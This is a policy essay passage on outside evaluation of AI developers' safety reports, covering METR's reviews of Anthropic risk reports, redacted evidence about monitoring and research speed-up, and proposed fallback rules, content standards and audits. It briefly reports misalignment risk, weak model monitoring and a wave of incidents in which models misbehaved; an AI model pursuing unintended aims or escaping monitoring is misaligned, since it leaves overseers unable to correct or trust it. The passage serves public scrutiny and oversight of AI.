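Short and Toffel also found that plants kept their commitments more often if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on threats. They argue that threats can weaken a company's own sense that it ought to comply. Regulators may also have threatened the plants they already distrusted, in which case the threats did no harm. The surveillance result holds under either explanation, and it suggests that a government would do better to inspect often than to issue strong warnings.

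The study concerns compliance with pollution law, where an inspector can visit a plant and compare its emissions with a legal limit. No comparable inspectors check American AI developers. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to evaluate self-driving safety reports because, similarly, nobody with authority would otherwise ask a company for the evidence behind its claims.

### What METR could see

In AI, the closest equivalent to an inspection is a review by an outside evaluator who can see private evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July.

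Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

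The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not overturn the conclusion for July, which depended mostly on what the models could not do. They matter more for later models, because Anthropic will have to rely more on monitoring as models become more capable.

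This was a fairly light check. The reviewers worked only from the report, without the wider access that Anthropic later gave METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions before publication. But a company with a veto can block a harsher review, so readers cannot assume the published reviews are typical.

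Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Its stated reason for relying on evaluators was that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers knew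 roughly what was missing, but they still had to trust METR's judgement.

A true disclosure can leave out useful detail. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by a factor of less than two. A reader could have imagined a factor anywhere from 1.2 to 1.9. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

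METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In March it found the evidence in an earlier report on sabotage generally clear (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). But in May it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research (METR, 2026). In November it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

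It is unclear how much the threat of a law contributed to this access. Federal bills were pending, and Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a recent wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Afterward, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training. These incidents gave Anthropic a reason to want outside scrutiny even if it expected no law.

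### Fallback rules, content standards and audits

Governments could make a threat more effective in several ways. They could pass a dated fallback rule, a law that takes effect on a fixed date only if companies have not met a stated standard by then. They could set a minimum content standard, which specifies what every safety report must contain. They could also require an outside audit, which gives an independent auditor the access needed to compare a report with the evidence behind it.

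| Design | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Risk of acting too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated fallback rule | Companies relax once a bill dies | Legislators must agree on a law now and keep to the date | The standard is out of date when the rule takes effect |
| Minimum content standard | Reports are vague or selective | Companies reveal more to competitors and attackers | Companies keep reporting a measure that no longer tracks danger |
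| Outside audit | Reports leave out or soften bad evidence | Skilled auditors need time and access to secrets | Auditors approve methods that nobody has shown to work |

#### A fallback rule that applies company by company

A fallback rule addresses the problem that Héritier and Eckert found, because the threat stays in place after companies have made their promises. Whether companies can free-ride depends on when the rule applies and to whom. Suppose good reports would cost each of ten developers $3 million a year and the fallback rule would cost each $10 million. If the rule applies to everyone unless at least eight developers publish good reports, two can publish nothing and still avoid it, and each developer will hope to be one of the two. If the rule applies only to developers whose own reports fall short, each saves $7 million by publishing good ones, whatever the others do.

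Under a fallback rule, somebody would still have to decide whether a report is good enough, and companies would lobby to postpone the date. The European Union gave many companies two more years when its stricter sustainability reporting rules were about to apply to them. A fallback rule would also need nearly as much support from legislators as an ordinary mandate. Its main advantage is that companies might oppose it less, because they could avoid the stricter duties by disclosing well.

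#### Specifying what a report must contain

A content standard would be easier to enforce, because anyone can see whether a required item is missing. SB 53 already lists topics but lets the company decide how much detail to give. A stricter standard could require each report to give the tests the company ran, the threshold it set beforehand, the result and the range of uncertainty. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to publish its central estimate of the speed-up in its research and acknowledge that the true figure might be above 2.

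Anthropic would probably have objected that such figures help competitors. The regulator could let companies report some figures as ranges or delay publishing them. Omissions would be much harder to deal with, because a reader who sees ten test results cannot tell whether the company ran an eleventh.

#### Giving auditors the right to object

An auditor with enough access can find the eleventh test. But audits cost more than published reports, and few people have the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models. Auditors can also become too friendly with companies that choose them and give them access. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. This removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators still have a reason to please the company if they want to be invited back.

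The terms of the audit therefore matter as much as the auditor's skill. An auditor could have a legal right to publish its conclusions and to say when a company's public report would mislead readers who cannot see the redacted evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic was a partial version of this. A government official who received the unredacted text, as the FRONTIER Act would require, could have the same right. Private access would then improve public disclosure even if most of the evidence stayed secret.

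#### Whether early standards freeze bad practice

Critics of all these designs can argue that AI safety is too immature for fixed standards. Some legal scholars defend threats for this reason, since a regulator can adjust a threat more easily than a law while an industry is changing quickly. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks companies and outside investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence, which the industry could later use to develop shared standards.

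Anthropic's August report listed thresholds for AI that automates research and for new biological and chemical weapons, both updated since its previous risk report. A statute that had fixed the old thresholds would already have differed from the company's own policy, which is a strong objection to writing today's danger thresholds into law.

This objection is weaker against requiring evidence. If developers publish their methods and results, outside scientists can find the flaws and competitors can copy what works. Cotra adds that readers could judge how well an evaluator did its job, which they cannot do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

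A requirement to publish evidence could still let developers choose better thresholds. When a developer changes a threshold, the regulator could require it to report results against both the old and the new one for the next year. The developer could then replace a poor threshold, but readers would notice if its latest model had crossed the old threshold but not the new one.
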